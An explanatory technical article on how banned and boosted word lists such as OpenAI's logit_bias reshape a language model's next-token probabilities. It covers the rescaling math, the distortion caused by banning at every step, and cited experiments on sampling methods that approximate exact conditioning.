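# Banned and boosted word lists for steering language models

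## How a language model chooses words, and where a word list acts

A banned word list keeps a language model from writing certain words, and a boosted word list makes certain words more likely. Both lists change the probabilities of each next piece of text as the model generates it, without changing the model itself.

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and estimates what comes next. During training, its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until its estimates fit a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in how to answer people.

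A language model writes in tokens. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a word together with the space before it, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more, and every token has an ID number. In a help article on word lists, OpenAI gives the ID of "time" as 2435 and the ID of " time", with a space in front, as 640, so the two are different tokens. A rarer word may be split into several tokens.

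### From scores to a sentence

At each step the model processes everything written so far, the user's prompt included, and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, positive or negative, on no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Only the gaps between logits matter: adding 3 to all of them changes nothing, while a gap of 1 between two tokens makes the higher one about 2.7 times as probable as the lower.

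Suppose someone asks a model how to warm up soup. The example below shows how the model might generate its answer, with invented probabilities and only the most likely candidates.

| Text so far | Likeliest next tokens | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (the question only) | "Heat" 0.40, "Use" 0.25, "Pour" 0.15 | "Heat" |
| Heat | " it" 0.50, " the" 0.35 | " it" |
| Heat it | " in" 0.60, " gently" 0.15 | " in" |
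| Heat it in | " a" 0.80, " the" 0.12 | " a" |
| Heat it in a | " pot" 0.56, " pan" 0.21, " saucepan" 0.13 | " pot" |
| Heat it in a pot | "." 0.90, " over" 0.06 | "." |

After the full stop, the model would likely give most of its probability to a special token that marks the end of the text, and generation would stop there.

At each step, the model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A separate and much simpler piece of software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text for the next step. Whoever runs the software can change the distribution before sampling, and a word list is one way to do that.

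Two other common changes are temperature and top-p. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. The fifth step of the soup answer shows the effect, if we pretend that only five tokens have any real chance:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " pot" | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| " pan" | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| " saucepan" | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
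| " microwave" | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| " bowl" | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Top-p cuts off the unlikely end of the distribution. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the reference page for text generation in the widely used open software library Transformers, defines it as keeping the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p or more. With p = 0.8 in the soup example, " pot" and " pan" together reach only 0.77, so " saucepan" is also kept, bringing the total to 0.90. The other two tokens are removed, and the probabilities of the remaining three are rescaled to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Top-p is therefore a kind of ban, recalculated at each step from the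 probabilities. A block list, which is a fixed list of words or tokens the model may not produce, removes the same tokens at every step, however likely they are.

Experiments on word lists also need some measure of what a list costs in quality, and the usual one is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | everything before it) )

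and lower is better. The six tokens of "Heat it in a pot." had probabilities 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.56 and 0.90, which gives a perplexity of about 1.66. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been picking among 1.66 equally likely tokens. Put " saucepan" (0.13) in place of " pot", leave the rest alone, and the figure rises to about 2.1, although the sentence is just as good. Perplexity is an imperfect stand-in for fluency for another reason too: dull, repetitive text is easy to predict and so tends to score well.

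### Four places where a word list can act

The earliest place a word list can act is the training data. A developer can delete every document that contains a listed word before training begins. The model then misses everything else in those documents too, and reversing the decision requires training the model again.

A list can also act on the prompt, with a service checking each incoming request against the list and rejecting those that match. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, shows such a check in its documentation, where a sample response includes a result for `custom_blocklists` among the filters applied to the user's prompt.

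A word list can change the next-token distribution after the model has computed its logits and before the software draws a token. It can lower the scores of some tokens, raise those of others, or rule tokens out completely.

The last place a word list can act is the finished text. A program can search the text for listed words and then delete them, mask them or withhold the answer. Deleting a word at this stage leaves a gap in the sentence, whereas a ban applied during generation leads the model to continue with something else.

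The word lists discussed here act directly on the next-token distribution. People easily confuse them with a request in the prompt to avoid certain words, since both have the same aim. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, includes a ready-made instruction to avoid "delve," "foster," "leverage" and various stock phrases. The model processes this instruction as more text. It changes the logits indirectly, by an amount nobody sets, so the unwanted words can still appear. A ban in the distribution reliably excludes the listed tokens, but the model can still say the same thing in other words.

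Instructions can also cover far more than a list can. The same OpenAI prompt includes instructions to avoid hyphenated compounds and to avoid contrasting a point with an alternative the user never raised. No set of token IDs can identify these patterns of grammar and argument. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, as better at following instructions than its predecessors, so an instruction may be enough for matters of style. But if a word must never appear, setting its probability to zero is more reliable than an instruction that the model usually follows.

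People use lists in spite of their crudeness because lists are cheap and plain. A list requires no training and no examples of good behaviour. It adds almost nothing to the computing bill: a few hundred additions per token, next to the billions of operations that produce the logits. It takes effect with the next token drawn, and its owner can withdraw it just as fast. And anyone can read the rule. A teacher or a lawyer can go through two hundred banned words line by line and object to the fortieth, which is impossible with the billions of numbers inside a model. (The readability does suffer a little when the software wants token IDs, since "640" means nothing to a lawyer.)

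### The control as users meet it

The best-known version of the control is `logit_bias`, a setting in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. The API's reference page, *Create chat completion*, defines `logit_bias` as a map from token IDs to numbers between −100 and 100. OpenAI's software adds each number to the token's logit before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 should make a token somewhat less or more likely, while −100 should ban it and 100 should make it the only token selected. A value of −100 is enough because it multiplies the token's exponential in the softmax formula by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The token's probability is still above zero, and according to the help article, −100 will block a token only "in most cases".

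OpenAI gives three examples there. A chat model asked to finish the words "Once upon a" would very probably continue with " time". It produced "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Poe's *The Raven*, when both IDs for "time" were set to −100. In the second example, for a cook who owns no pot, a bias of −100 on the token for "pot" may lead the model to write "saucepan". The third example boosts the token for "microwave" for a site with microwave recipes. A bias of 1 often failed to bring the word in, 10 brought it in too often, and OpenAI settled on 5. The article gives no counts, so these numbers only illustrate tuning by hand and may not carry over to another model or prompt.

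A word list can include tokens that aren't words. In Microsoft's example, a bias of −100 on the end-of-text token prevents the model from ending its answer in the usual way.

Open inference software, which people use to run models on their own machines, offers the same control under several names. In Transformers, `suppress_tokens` sets the log-probability of each listed token to minus infinity, so its probability is exactly zero. A related setting does this only at the beginning of the output. `bad_words_ids` bans sequences of token IDs, so it can handle words that span several tokens, and `sequence_bias` applies a bonus or penalty to a sequence. Some of these edits leave probabilities that no longer sum to one, so Hugging Face strongly recommends turning on an option that rescales the scores afterwards.

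vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, has a `logit_bias` setting of its own and a `bad_words` setting that takes ordinary text, so the user need not look up IDs. It also has the reverse of a block list: `allowed_token_ids` removes every token except the listed ones. That is useful when the only acceptable answers are, say, "yes" and "no". A third program, TensorRT-LLM from the chip maker NVIDIA, has an option called `bad`. According to NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.sampling_params*, the listed strings "redirect the generation" when they occur, so that they stay out of the returned text.

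### Which hosted models still accept it

OpenAI's reference still lists `logit_bias` in late 2026, but support for it is declining with reasoning models, which write out long working, mostly hidden from the user, before they answer. OpenAI warns that support for parameters differs between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models", but doesn't list which models accept `logit_bias`.

Microsoft is more explicit about the OpenAI models it hosts. It lists `logit_bias` as unsupported with reasoning models, along with temperature, top-p and the options that return token probabilities. Its tables of these models run from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). An older version of the documentation, from the o-series period, listed the same exclusions, so the restriction has lasted through several generations.

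It is less clear whether the GPT-6 models accept a bias. In its guide to the family, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the probability options unless reasoning effort is set to "none", but the guide does not mention `logit_bias`. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives "low" as Astra's minimum. Given Microsoft's rule for the earlier models, Astra will probably reject a bias. Terra and Luna might accept one at "none", which a developer could check with a test request.

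In *Migrate to the Responses API*, OpenAI also recommends its newer Responses interface for all new projects, but it still supports the chat interface, which accepts `logit_bias`. In an earlier release of OpenAI's library for the Ruby programming language, the parameters of a Responses request include temperature and top-p but not `logit_bias`.

The older models that answer without hidden reasoning are therefore the most likely to accept a bias. OpenAI still lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in its reference and has announced no end date for them. It plans to shut down GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model it used for its "Once upon a" example) on October 23, 2026.

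None of these limits applies to someone who runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the trained numbers) for anyone to download. That person also controls the sampling software and can edit the distribution at every step, including the steps a reasoning model takes before it answers.

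## Banning a word at one step: set its probability to zero and rescale the rest

A ban takes the next-token distribution, sets every banned token to zero, and divides what is left by its sum so that the probabilities add up to one again. Write p(w) for the probability the model gives to token w, B for the set of banned tokens, and b for the banned mass, which is the total probability of everything in B at this step. The new distribution q is

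q(w) = 0 if w is in B

q(w) = p(w) / (1 − b) if w is not in B

Suppose the text so far is "Only a true" and the model assigns the probabilities below, which are invented for this example. The ban covers only " idiot", so b is 0.30 and the software divides every other probability by 0.70.

| Next token | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| " idiot" | 0.30 | 0 | −0.300 |
| " fool" | 0.25 | 0.357 | +0.107 |
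| " genius" | 0.20 | 0.286 | +0.086 |
| " friend" | 0.15 | 0.214 | +0.064 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0.143 | +0.043 |

Rescaling multiplies the probability of every remaining word by the same 1.43, so the ratios between them don't change. " fool" was 1.67 times as likely as " friend" before the ban and still is. But the same factor adds more to a larger probability, so " fool" gains the largest share of the freed probability. That is unwelcome here because " fool" is the other insult. The ban takes 0.30 off the chance of an insult and rescaling adds 0.107 back, so the chance falls from 0.55 to 0.357.

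The software usually sets a banned token's logit to minus infinity, and the softmax then rescales the other tokens' probabilities automatically. Under greedy decoding the rescaling makes no difference, because the software picks the most probable remaining token.

A cruder procedure, rejection sampling, gives the same distribution. It draws a token from p, discards it if it is banned, and draws again. An allowed token w can come up on the first draw, on the second after one rejection, and so on, so its total probability is p(w) × (1 + b + b² + …) = p(w) / (1 − b). *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) makes this comparison. Rejection sampling takes 1 / (1 − b) draws on average, which is 1.4 in the example but 100 when the banned mass is 0.99.

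### Why this is the smallest change that obeys the ban

The software could share out the freed 0.30 in other ways. It could give all of it to " friend", for instance, which would look like an improvement. The case for proportional rescaling is that it stays as close as possible to the model's own distribution, where the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures closeness. For two distributions r and p it is

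D(r‖p) = Σ r(w) ln( r(w) / p(w) )

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as r puts probability on tokens that p makes unlikely.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives a proof in three lines. Take any distribution r that avoids B. For every surviving token, p(w) = (1 − b) q(w), so

D(r‖p) = Σ r(w) ln( r(w) / ((1 − b) q(w)) ) = D(r‖q) − ln(1 − b)

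The last term does not depend on r, which leaves only D(r‖q) to minimise. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum of r(w) ln( q(w) / r(w) ) is at most the sum of q(w) − r(w), which is at most zero. D(r‖q) is the negative of the first sum, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals q. So q is the unique closest distribution, and its divergence from p is −ln(1 − b).

Banning a list of words is the same as conditioning on the event that the next token is not on the list. In *On Convergence of Conditional Probability Measures*, Sugawara (1985) proved for probability in general that conditioning on an event gives the distribution nearest to the original in which that event is certain. The divergence between the two distributions is minus the logarithm of the event's original probability. For example, if we learn that a fair die landed on an odd number, the nearest distribution gives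 1, 3 and 5 a probability of one third each.

The size of the change depends only on the banned mass b, and equals the natural logarithm of the factor that multiplies the surviving words' probabilities. It is 0.36 at b = 0.30 (a factor of 1.43), 0.69 at b = 0.50 (a factor of 2) and 4.6 at b = 0.99 (a factor of 100). Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use the same formula for software that forces a model to write in a fixed format. They call 1 − b the "feasible mass" and treat a low value as the warning sign. Even a long list of banned words barely changes the distribution if the model was very unlikely to use any of them.

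Which distribution is closest to the original depends on how we measure distance. Proportional rescaling is closest under the Kullback-Leibler measure, which penalises changes in the ratios between the surviving tokens. Its divergence is 0.36, compared with 0.49 for giving the whole 0.30 to " friend". If we instead measure how much probability moves from one token to another, every scheme that takes 0.30 from " idiot" and only adds to the other tokens ties at 0.30.

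Moving away from the model's original distribution can also improve the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* proves that zeroing and renormalising brings the model closer to the text we want if that text would never contain the banned tokens at this point. The improvement is again −ln(1 − b), so whether this number measures a loss or a gain depends on whether the banned tokens belonged there.

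Ordinary masking and the divergence-minimising method in *(G)I-DLE* (Lee, 2025) give the same distribution, so the paper's formulas do not support its claim that masking distorts the remaining words' probabilities and that the new method repairs this. The method's extra step subtracts ln(1 − b) from the score of every remaining word, and subtracting the same constant from all of these scores does not change the softmax output.

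Lee put 90 open-ended questions about Korean language and culture to four Qwen2.5 models, banned tokens with Chinese, Japanese or Russian characters, and had GPT-4o mark the answers from 1 to 5. The average scores of the two supposedly different methods never differed by more than 0.07, and a rough calculation from the published variances suggests that each difference is within one standard error. The ban itself seems to have helped a little. All four models scored higher with it, and the largest gain from ordinary masking over plain generation, from 4.72 to 4.90 for the 7-billion-parameter model, is about twice its standard error. Stray Chinese characters in a Korean answer are nearly always a mistake, so this is the favourable case, where the target really does avoid the banned tokens.

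### Banning before or after top-p

A ban changes the running total that top-p compares with its threshold, so the order of the two steps matters. With a threshold of 0.7 in the "Only a true" example:

| | Tokens left | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ban first, then top-p | " fool", " genius", " friend" | 0.417, 0.333, 0.250 |
| Top-p first, then ban | " fool", " genius" | 0.556, 0.444 |

In the second row, " idiot" counts for 0.30 of the threshold before the ban removes it, so " friend" is never included. This leaves fewer words to choose from and, in this example, raises the chance of an insult.

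A lower threshold makes the problem worse. At 0.3, top-p keeps only " idiot". The ban then removes it, leaving no token to sample, and the formula divides by zero because b is now 1. Banning first avoids this as long as the list leaves at least one token with a probability above zero. The open library EasyDeL follows that order, applying top-p and temperature after other changes to the logits and just before sampling.

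When temperature is the only other adjustment, a total ban has the same effect whether it is applied before or after, because minus infinity divided by any temperature is still minus infinity. The order does matter for a finite penalty, since a penalty of −10 applied before a temperature of 2 becomes −5.

### What the ban guarantees

A listed token's probability is exactly zero, so it cannot appear at any step where the ban applies. This holds for any prompt, because the software applies the ban after the model has finished its computation. A prompt that makes the model more likely to produce the word only raises b.

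A ban works only if the server applies it. Schmalbach's *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* describes an informal test from July 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. On one host's copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a bias of −100 removed every word on his list, but the model then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. An endpoint for another model, GPT-OSS, accepted the same setting but ignored it. Anyone relying on a hosted ban should first test it with a word the model would otherwise be sure to use.

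The ban doesn't guarantee anything about the text's meaning. The formula contains only probabilities and a list of words, with no information that " fool" is an insult or " friend" is a kind word. The text becomes more harmless if the remaining words are mostly harmless, but if they are mostly other insults, very little changes except the wording.

### When the banned word is the only right answer

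The same ban, with the capitalised form added, can cause a factual error when the question is about literature. Suppose the text so far is "Prince Myshkin is the hero of Dostoevsky's novel The", and the model gives " Idiot" 0.99, " Brothers" 0.006, " Gambler" 0.002 and everything else 0.002 (again invented). The ban removes " Idiot" and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 100. The probability of " Brothers", the start of *The Brothers Karamazov*, rises to 0.60, so an error that would have appeared in about one in 170 answers now appears in most of them.

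The remaining words keep their ratios here too, but those ratios are of little use because they come from the tail of the distribution, which contained only wrong answers. The model also has no information about the ban, so it computes the same logits as before, and the software picks the most probable remaining word.

Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* gives an example of this with GPT-3, a real though now very old model that was OpenAI's main one in 2020. Latitude makes AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story, and published the article about six months into GPT-3's trial release. The example used greedy decoding and a prompt asking for the capital of France. GPT-3 gave " Paris" a probability of 41%, " par" 13%, and " France", " The" and " fr" about 2% each.

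Latitude first tried a bias of −1 on " Paris". The answer was still " Paris", now at 20% against 18% for " par". A bias of −1 multiplies the token's probability by 0.37, which lowers the total to 0.74. Rescaling the total to 1 should then multiply every other token's probability by 1.35, a rise of 0.30 in log-probability. In the log-probabilities Latitude printed, the four other tokens rose by between 0.26 and 0.31.

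A bias of −10 is close to a total ban, and it did keep " Paris" out. GPT-3 wrote " paris" instead, in lower case, from the two tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude suppressed " par" as well, the answer became "France is a country". (The printed code for this last request shows −1 for " Paris", presumably a slip, because −1 had already failed and the text gives −10.)

That sentence is true but doesn't answer the question. The rescaling formula implies that the two suppressed tokens had a combined probability of 0.54. With them suppressed, " France" led with about 4.2% against 4.1% for " The", so a near tie between two unlikely openings determined what the user would read. OpenAI's ban on "pot" went better because "saucepan" could replace it. The ban works the same way in both cases, but the capital of France has no equivalent second name.

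The arithmetic of banning a word has not changed since GPT-3, but GPT-3 is poor evidence of what a current model would write in the same position. A stronger model might reach the right answer indirectly, such as by describing the city. The test is also hard to repeat on OpenAI's more recent models, because all nine that Schmalbach tried, from GPT-5.2 Chat to GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected `logit_bias`.

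Latitude also let its players ban words from their own stories. Some players disliked "suddenly", for example, because it tended to come just before their character's death. The software searched GPT-3's vocabulary for every single-token form of the word, found three (" suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly") and gave each a bias of −100. For a word made of several tokens, it lowered the probability of the first token, and Latitude acknowledged that this could also block rare but acceptable words. The game's safe mode applied ready-made lists in the same way.

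AI Dungeon later withdrew its Banned Words feature. Its *What happened to Banned Words?* gives two main reasons. Players thought in words and topics, but the bias acted on tokens, so banned subjects kept turning up. Newer models also no longer supported logit bias, so players' lists had no effect on those models. Players now give the model a written instruction instead. AI Dungeon advises them to describe what the story should contain, because telling a model to avoid something can bring it up.

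## What repeated banning does to a whole text

Setting a banned word's probability to zero and rescaling the rest is the smallest change that keeps the word out of one next-token distribution. A long answer takes hundreds of such steps, and their combined effect is usually not the smallest change that keeps the word out of the whole answer. Some texts without banned words appear far more often than the model's own probabilities would justify, and these tend to be texts in which a banned word was very likely at some point.

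Suppose a model continues "You" with " are" or " seem", each with probability 0.5. The next word is an insult with probability 0.9 after " are" and 0.1 after " seem". Otherwise it is " kind". The block list contains the insult.

| Text | Unaltered model | Ban at each step | Unaltered model, clean texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| " are" + insult | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| " are kind" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
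| " seem" + insult | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| " seem kind" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column is the conditional distribution, which drops the two insulting texts and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.50. Stepwise banning gives a different result because it changes nothing at the first step. Neither " are" nor " seem" is on the list, so half of the texts still begin with " are". The ban then forces all of these to continue with " kind", which the model would otherwise have written after " are" only one time in ten.

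There are two reasons to treat the conditional distribution as the right target. First, it preserves the odds between clean texts, which is the formal goal in *AdapTrack* (2025). The model wrote " seem kind" nine times as often as " are kind". Conditioning keeps that ratio, while stepwise banning makes the two equally likely. Second, of all distributions over clean texts, it has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the unaltered model, 0.69 here compared with 1.20 for stepwise banning. The proof is the same as for one step, with whole texts in place of tokens.

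### The ratio between the two distributions

Write P(x) for the probability that the unaltered model gives to a complete text x, and b_t for the banned mass at step t of that text. A ban divides the probability of each surviving token by 1 − b_t, so stepwise banning produces a clean text x of n tokens with probability

S(x) = P(x) / [(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) … (1 − bₙ)]

Let Z be the probability that the unaltered model writes a clean text. The conditional distribution divides every clean text by the same number:

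C(x) = P(x) / Z

The ratio of the two is

S(x) / C(x) = Z / [(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) … (1 − bₙ)]

In the example, Z is 0.5. The product is 0.1 for " are kind", which appears five times as often as it should, and 0.9 for " seem kind", which appears 0.56 times as often as it should. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) derive the inverse of this ratio in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. They also show that Z is the average of the product over the texts that stepwise banning generates, so a text appears too often when its product is below that average.

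Each time a text comes close to using a banned word, stepwise banning raises the text's probability, and these increases multiply. Suppose two texts contain no banned words and are equally likely under the unaltered model. In the first, banned words had a total probability of 0.5 at ten steps and zero at the rest, while in the second they had zero probability throughout. Stepwise banning makes the first text 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the second. With a list of slurs, the first text might be a hostile rant with other words where the slurs would have been.

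*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes an even more lopsided case. A model writes two letters, each A or B, and the only forbidden text is AA. The model starts with A half of the time, and after an A it writes B with a probability of only 0.0001. Without the ban, it would write AB about once in 20,000 texts. With stepwise banning, it writes AB half of the time.

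### What an exact ban would need to know

The conditional distribution can also be written one token at a time, with the exact probability of the next token w proportional to p(w) × c(w). Here c(w) is the chance that the unaltered model, after writing w, would finish the text without a banned word. In the example, c is 0.1 after " are" and 0.9 after " seem", so the even split at the first step becomes 0.1 and 0.9. Stepwise banning in effect sets c to 1 for every token that isn't on the list.

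Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, measured the effect on Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then masked tokens so that it could write only 00000 or a five-digit string beginning with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%. A string ending in 1 can plausibly start with 0, but after a first 0 the mask allowed only 00000, which does not end in 1.

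Calculating c exactly means adding up the probabilities of all clean continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing the corresponding sum is #P-hard even when the rule is just that a text must have a fixed length and end with the end-of-text token. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to solve one. The proof doesn't cover every block list, but it makes a general shortcut unlikely.

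### A test on a list of swear words

Most experiments on this distortion involve computer code and other strict formats. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) tested it on an ordinary list of profanity and slurs, comparing stepwise banning with Gen-C, the paper's own approximation to the conditional distribution.

Gen-C first has the model write a complete text. For each position, it then computes how likely every other token would be there, given the rest of the text. It treats the positions as independent, which makes it easy to draw variants that contain no listed word. To correct for this simplification, it weights the variants, mainly by their probability under the model, and picks one according to the weights.

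The model was Llama 3 8B and the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of nearly 100,000 text openings. Perspective API, an online classifier, scored the continuations. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of several continuations was toxic. (The paper gives the number of continuations as 5 in one place and 25 in another.)

| | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
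|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 14.26% | 38.30% | 7.60% | 14.45 |
| Ban at each step | 12.47% | 32.43% | 6.93% | 14.50 |
| Gen-C | 11.04% | 28.00% | 6.35% | 14.50 |

On toxic prompts, Gen-C lowered the figure by 10.3 points and stepwise banning lowered it by 5.9, with the same list and perplexity. Gen-C's larger reduction fits the formula, since conditioning makes openings that usually lead to a swear word less likely. Part of the gap may also come from Gen-C's check for unusual ways of splitting a listed word into tokens. It is unclear from the paper whether the stepwise ban included this check.

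### Rejection sampling: exact but slow

To sample exactly from the conditional distribution, the software can let the unaltered model write a text, discard it if it contains a banned word, and start again from the beginning. Every clean text then appears with probability P(x) / Z. Redrawing only the banned token, as in the one-step version of rejection sampling, gives the stepwise distribution instead.

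Whole-text rejection is really a filter on finished text combined with a retry, so it needs no access to the logits and works with hosted models that refuse `logit_bias`. The drawback is the number of attempts, which averages 1 / Z. If the banned mass is b at each of 500 steps, Z is (1 − b)⁵⁰⁰:

| Banned mass per step | Chance of a clean text | Attempts per clean text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
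| 0.001 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0066 | 152 |
| 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | about 140 billion |

Software that receives the tokens as they are generated can abandon an attempt as soon as a banned word appears, so most failed attempts are short. At b = 0.01, it would generate about 15,000 tokens for each clean text of 500. That is 30 times the length of the text instead of 152 times, but still too slow for a chat assistant.

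### Cheaper approximations

Melcer and colleagues point out that several methods differ mainly in how far they go back after a banned word. Stepwise banning goes back one token, while rejection sampling goes back to the beginning. The Antislop sampler, a tool for removing overused phrases, goes back to where the phrase began. The methods below either use a better rule for how far to go back or use information from earlier failed attempts.

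"Grammar-Aligned Decoding", by Park and colleagues, presents an algorithm that estimates c from the texts it has already written. The algorithm starts with ordinary stepwise banning and records the banned probability mass at each step. When a text is complete, it works backwards from the last token and lowers its estimate of c for every opening it passed through. It then uses the new estimates to write the next text.

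In the " are"/" seem" example, suppose the first text is " are kind". The software has now measured that 0.9 of the probability after " are" was banned, so it sets c to 0.1 there and leaves it at 1 after " seem". The probability that the next text begins with " are" is then 0.05 / 0.55, or 0.09. Once the software has also written " seem kind", both estimates are exact and this probability is 0.10.

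Real texts have far more possible openings, so learning takes much longer. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks with Mistral-7B. On one programming problem, their method gave a correct answer 1,588 times, compared with 12 for stepwise masking. On another, their method gave 69 correct answers and stepwise masking gave 363. In some tasks the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. The estimates apply only to the prompt they came from, so the method suits someone who wants thousands of outputs from one prompt, but not a chat service that answers each question once.

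*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a faster exact method. The method works like rejection sampling, but after each attempt it rules out every forbidden continuation along the path, including those the model did not choose. With a block list, one attempt would therefore rule out all the listed words at each point it passed through, while a simpler method would rule out only the word that appeared. In tests that generated input files for a database program, the simpler method still rejected over 99% of its attempts after 1,000 samples in some cases, while the new method rejected between 70% and 95% after 100. Even at 70%, the software discards more than two texts for each one it keeps.

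**Approximately Aligned Decoding** usually keeps most of a text when a banned string appears in it. The software first removes that string's probability from its record of the distribution. It then goes through the text from the start and compares each token's new probability with its old one. It keeps any token whose probability has not fallen, and keeps the others with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old. At the first token it rejects, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability rose and continues writing from there.

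Suppose the model writes " are" and the insult. Removing that text lowers the probability of " are" from 0.5 to 0.09, so the software keeps " are" with probability 0.18 and otherwise switches to " seem". Across all the branches, " are kind" has a final probability of about 0.13, much closer to the correct 0.10 than the 0.50 from stepwise banning.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method by giving Mistral-7B-Instruct five tasks, such as explaining how to tie a tie, and forbidding five different vowels in each task, one vowel at a time. Four AI researchers rated the outputs without knowing which method had produced them. The version of Park's algorithm in this test restarted from the beginning after every forbidden letter.

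| Method | Quality (1–5) | Keeps to the spirit of the rule (1–3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ban at each step | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| Park's algorithm | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

Without the letter I, stepwise banning produced instructions for a "necktube" with measurements in "unches". The software had presumably already written "neck" before it ruled out "tie". Approximately Aligned Decoding could go back and choose another word. Park's algorithm got a low rating because it often reached the limit of 2,000 model runs after a few words. The test had only 25 texts per method and one rater for each text, but the gap in quality between the two faster methods is nearly a full point. Banning a vowel is also much harsher than banning a list of swear words, because it affects almost every sentence.

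**Weighted rejection sampling.** The software writes several texts in parallel, applies a stepwise ban to each, and weights each by its product of (1 − b_t). As the texts grow, it drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. At the end it picks one text at random in proportion to the weights. In the example, " are kind" has a weight of 0.1 and " seem kind" 0.9. If the software writes complete texts without dropping or copying any, then picks one by weight, the probability of " are kind" is 0.30 with two texts and 0.15 with five, and it approaches 0.10 as the number of texts grows.

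Much of the paper by Lipkin and colleagues is about rules that are slow to check, such as whether a partial database query is still valid. Checking every token would take too long, so the software draws one token and checks it. If the token is invalid, the software removes it and draws again. After finding a valid token, it continues until it finds a second. Its estimate of 1 − b is (1 − ψ) / (n + 1), where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. The estimate is correct on average. For a block list of tokens, the software can add up the banned tokens' probabilities directly, so it doesn't need this step and only the paper's weighting is useful.

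The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B models and the time per example in seconds. The scores measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure how drug-like the molecule is.

| Task | No constraint | Stepwise | Weighted, five texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 (0.8 s) | 0.57 (1.1 s) | 0.61 (5.3 s) |
| JSON data files | 0.68 (2.4 s) | 0.78 (3.8 s) | 0.90 (10.5 s) |
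| Goals for a planning program | 0.03 (1.1 s) | 0.18 (0.8 s) | 0.53 (2.6 s) |
| Molecules | 0.15 (0.5 s) | 0.57 (0.6 s) | 0.57 (1.5 s) |
| Text patterns | 0.57 (0.1 s) | 0.99 (0.1 s) | 0.99 (0.4 s) |

Weighting took roughly three to five times as long as the stepwise method and improved results on three of the five tasks. Lipkin and colleagues explain that in the other two, the checker accepts a partial text only if some valid ending exists, so the stepwise method never reaches a dead end. Blocking words is more like those two tasks, since a model can nearly always continue without a swear word. The large gains on JSON and planning are therefore weak evidence about word lists, and the swear-word test by Ahmed and colleagues is more relevant.

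### When the distortion is too small to matter

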